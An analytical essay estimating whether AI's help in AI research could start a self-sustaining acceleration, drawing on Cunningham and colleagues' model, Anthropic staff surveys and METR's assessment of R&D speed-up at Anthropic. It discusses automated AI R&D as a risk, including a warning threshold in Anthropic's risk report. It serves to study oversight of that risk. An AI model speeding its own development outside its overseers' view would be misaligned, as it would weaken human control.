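AI is probably better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can start an acceleration that soon ends, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary steps, whose efficiencies are *A*₁ and *A*₂, and AI can improve only the second. If the compute costs of the steps add up, overall efficiency *A* follows

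$$\frac{1}{A}=\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}$$

Let each step cost 50 units of compute at first.

| Gain in the step that AI improves | Cost of the other step | Cost of the improved step | Overall gain | Effect of a further 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 10-fold | 50 | 5 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 50 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

However good the AI becomes at its step, training never becomes more than twice as efficient, and the feedback weakens well before that limit. If the loop through the improved step started with a strength of 1.5, above the threshold of one, its strength would be only 0.27 after the tenfold gain, because each further improvement to the step would add so little to the efficiency of training as a whole.

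The same AI therefore does less for a project that AI has already helped. If weaker AI has made the second step ten times as efficient, total cost has fallen from 100 to 55, and a much better AI working on that step can reduce it only to 50. That raises the project's efficiency by at most 10 per cent, whereas the same AI could have doubled the efficiency of a project that had received no help. The project that has already had help can gain more only if the better AI can also improve the other step.

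A spurt also ends when a component reaches its own limit. If the low-level programs that run a model already use half of a chip's capacity, their efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, as with these programs, and less with new model designs, which take expensive training runs to test.

They cite a METR experiment that looks like a small growth spurt. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, but they suggest that more copies of the same AI would have achieved little there. A more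 capable AI might have found improvements that these agents missed.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

With a return to research of one and a capability response of 6.5, the research response has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as 15 per cent more research productivity for each point on the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

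To estimate the actual figure, they go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its first coding agent. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI multiplies their output by four. If research effort rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added

$$4^{1/16}-1\approx 9\%$$

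This 9 per cent is a compound rate, so the comparable threshold is closer to 17 per cent than 15. At 9 per cent per point, making algorithms ten times as efficient raises research effort less than fourfold, and the product of the three numbers is 0.56. For the product to reach one, the staff would have needed almost twelve times the output.

In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the one from capability to algorithmic progress. The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier report, had already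 recommended that Anthropic frame its surveys differently and ask more people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI helped about as much as if everyone had worked 1.55 times as fast. Using 1.55 instead of four would lower the 9 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

The calculation has two further problems. It combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the test score of a different model, Opus 4.8. It also treats staff output as the whole research effort. If labour and experiments each count for half of research, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and each point adds 4.4 per cent.

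The assumption that AI gave no help in early 2025 matters less. METR (2026) found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19 per cent longer on tasks in early 2025. Starting from that slower pace would raise the 9 per cent to only about 10. In METR's later study, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers returning from the first study and 4 per cent less for new recruits, but both results are consistent with AI having no effect. METR thinks the real gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out of the experiment.

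The corrections so far mostly lower the figure, but it is an average over 16 points, and the recent rate could be higher. Suppose AI had raised research effort by only 10 per cent over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last eight. Each early point would then have added about 1 per cent, and each later point over 17 per cent, which is enough to pass the threshold.

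The threshold is just as uncertain. The next table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year and changes only the estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research response needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 52% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 17% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 8% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9 per cent a point is already enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that use of AI made up 5 per cent of research spending, the return to research would fall to about 0.7, and the threshold would rise to about 25 per cent. So the available estimates don't settle whether the feedback is strong enough, even though 9 is below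 15.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the research response without asking anybody how productive they feel. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the research response equals

$$\gamma\times S_K$$

where *S*ₖ is the share of research spending that goes on running AI, and γ measures how much better AI is worth compared with more copies of it. Older data put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, which makes one point on the index worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies. At the higher value, the company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI to pass the threshold. At the lower value, even the whole budget would fall just short. With 5 per cent of the budget, each point would add about 1 per cent, far less than the survey implies.

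This method also has weak data, since γ combines two separate studies of older models. But it shows that the research response should rise as companies spend more on AI labour, and their spending is growing quickly. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at customer prices, passed its monthly staff costs in April 2026. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. These figures don't give *S*ₖ, because customer prices may be well above what Anthropic pays to run the model, and the staff costs leave out pay in shares.

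All of this assumes fixed hardware. If more capable AI also brings in money for computers, that feedback adds to the 0.56 from the research loop, and the two together need to reach one. In the simplest case, where extra money only buys training compute, each point would have to raise the company's budget by about 7 per cent. That would not be hard for a company growing as Anthropic has, with revenue in the third quarter of 2026 that was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. But investors fund much of AI companies' spending, and chips and power stations take time to build, so this loop is slower than one that runs through software.

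### What the laboratories count

Anthropic publishes more than its competitors about AI's part in its own research. The most dramatic result comes from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

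Anthropic warns against reading this result as a gain in real training speed, because the result depends on how much room the original code left for improvement. Every model starts the test from the same code, whereas a real laboratory starts from code that its staff and earlier models have already improved. Suppose they had already made it 40 times as fast as the original. A model that could bring it to 52 times the original speed would then speed it up by a factor of only 1.3. The test is good evidence that Claude has become better at this kind of work, but a company whose code is already well optimized would gain less from the same ability.

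Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the best model from five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Such an AI is useful for a second opinion, but a laboratory that always followed its advice would override many good decisions.

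In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

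Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as a whole. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, it rates work on a six-level scale that Epoch developed, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

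This share is hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude removed all the human time from 26 per cent of the work and none from the rest, people would finish 1.35 times as fast. But supervising Claude takes time, and Claude also saves time on work where it only collaborates. The index also doesn't measure how long the remaining decisions take. Two companies could both score 26 per cent even if one needed a few more weeks of work before its AI could take over the rest and the other needed years.

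People's attention already appears to be scarce. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its human staff for the first time in March 2026. But the agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, so an agent that never waited would finish in a fifth of the time. Setting up, directing and supervising agents took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. Anthropic has also found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

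OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but we can't infer from a target date how much its current AI contributes.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

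### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

METR published that review together with the most direct evidence so far, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

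METR gives a wider range for the true change in pace, from 1.3 to 3 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. Globaia's summary of the assessment adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without that extra help, and AI made it about 1.6 times as fast again. METR's figure of almost two is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It would also surprise some careful observers, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI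 in 2027*. The scores of the unreleased models make it harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

Other measures of AI's effect at Anthropic gave much larger numbers in the same months.

| What somebody counted | Factor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer | More than 45 | 2024 |
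| Output, as staff estimate it | About 12 | Working without AI |
| Rise in test scores | 1.9 | The pace before October 2025 |

The volume of code is the weakest measure of progress, because a line that takes little effort to write may be worth little. Staff may also overestimate their own output, especially in the informal Slack polls that produced the figure of 12. But even if everyone judges correctly, we should expect a large gap between output and progress. With Davidson and Houlden's constants and the same computers, having twelve times as many workers makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, and having workers who are twelve times faster makes it 3.5 times as fast. If software supplies half of AI progress and everything else stays the same, overall progress would be 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast. METR's estimate of 1.9 is in the middle of that range, though partly by luck, since the 12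 describes only the newest model and the 1.9 covers a whole year.

The polls also suggest that the research response is rising. Staff estimated that the newest internal model gave them twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, research effort must double with every 4.5-point rise in the index to sustain an acceleration. Taken at face value, the staff's estimates would pass that threshold if the newer model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, or less than about 2.3 points above it if labour is only half of research effort.

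The assessment has serious limits, some of which METR points out. The index consists of easy-to-check tasks, so the scores may exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, in their model, the abilities that help improve algorithms can accelerate while broader ones don't. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

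Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge the point that matters most for what happens next. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said publishing what drives the speed-up could help other companies speed up too. He agreed with many of the conclusions, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research.

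### How much of the jump has already happened

With METR's figures, we can roughly estimate how much of the jump from full automation is still to come. Suppose software used to supply half of AI progress and accounts for the whole increase in pace. If AI progress overall is now 1.9 times as fast as before, software progress is 2.8 times as fast. The table compares this with Davidson and Houlden's median of 8 for AI that does all research tasks with 900 times the labour.

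| Overall pace now | Software pace now | Jump still to come if full automation gives 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Davidson and Houlden's range for the speed-up from full automation starts at 2. On METR's central estimate, AI that mostly assists people has already exceeded that. Either the bottom of the range is now too low, or the test scores overstate progress. Davidson and Houlden's comparison period is also earlier than METR's, which already included some help from AI. Correcting for this difference would raise today's pace relative to their baseline and leave a smaller jump from full automation.

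The jump still to come will likely shrink further while AI remains an assistant, but none of these measurements shows what happens after the jump. METR observed Anthropic during a period of growth, when its staff increased more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues' condition applies to a company that has stopped adding staff and computers. Anthropic could have doubled its pace whether its loop would die out or keep accelerating without added staff and computers.

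Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could help distinguish these cases by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version of the experiment would use AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The company would have to ask again with each new generation of AI, because the value of extra researchers depends on how much work AI already does and how many experiments the company's computers can run.
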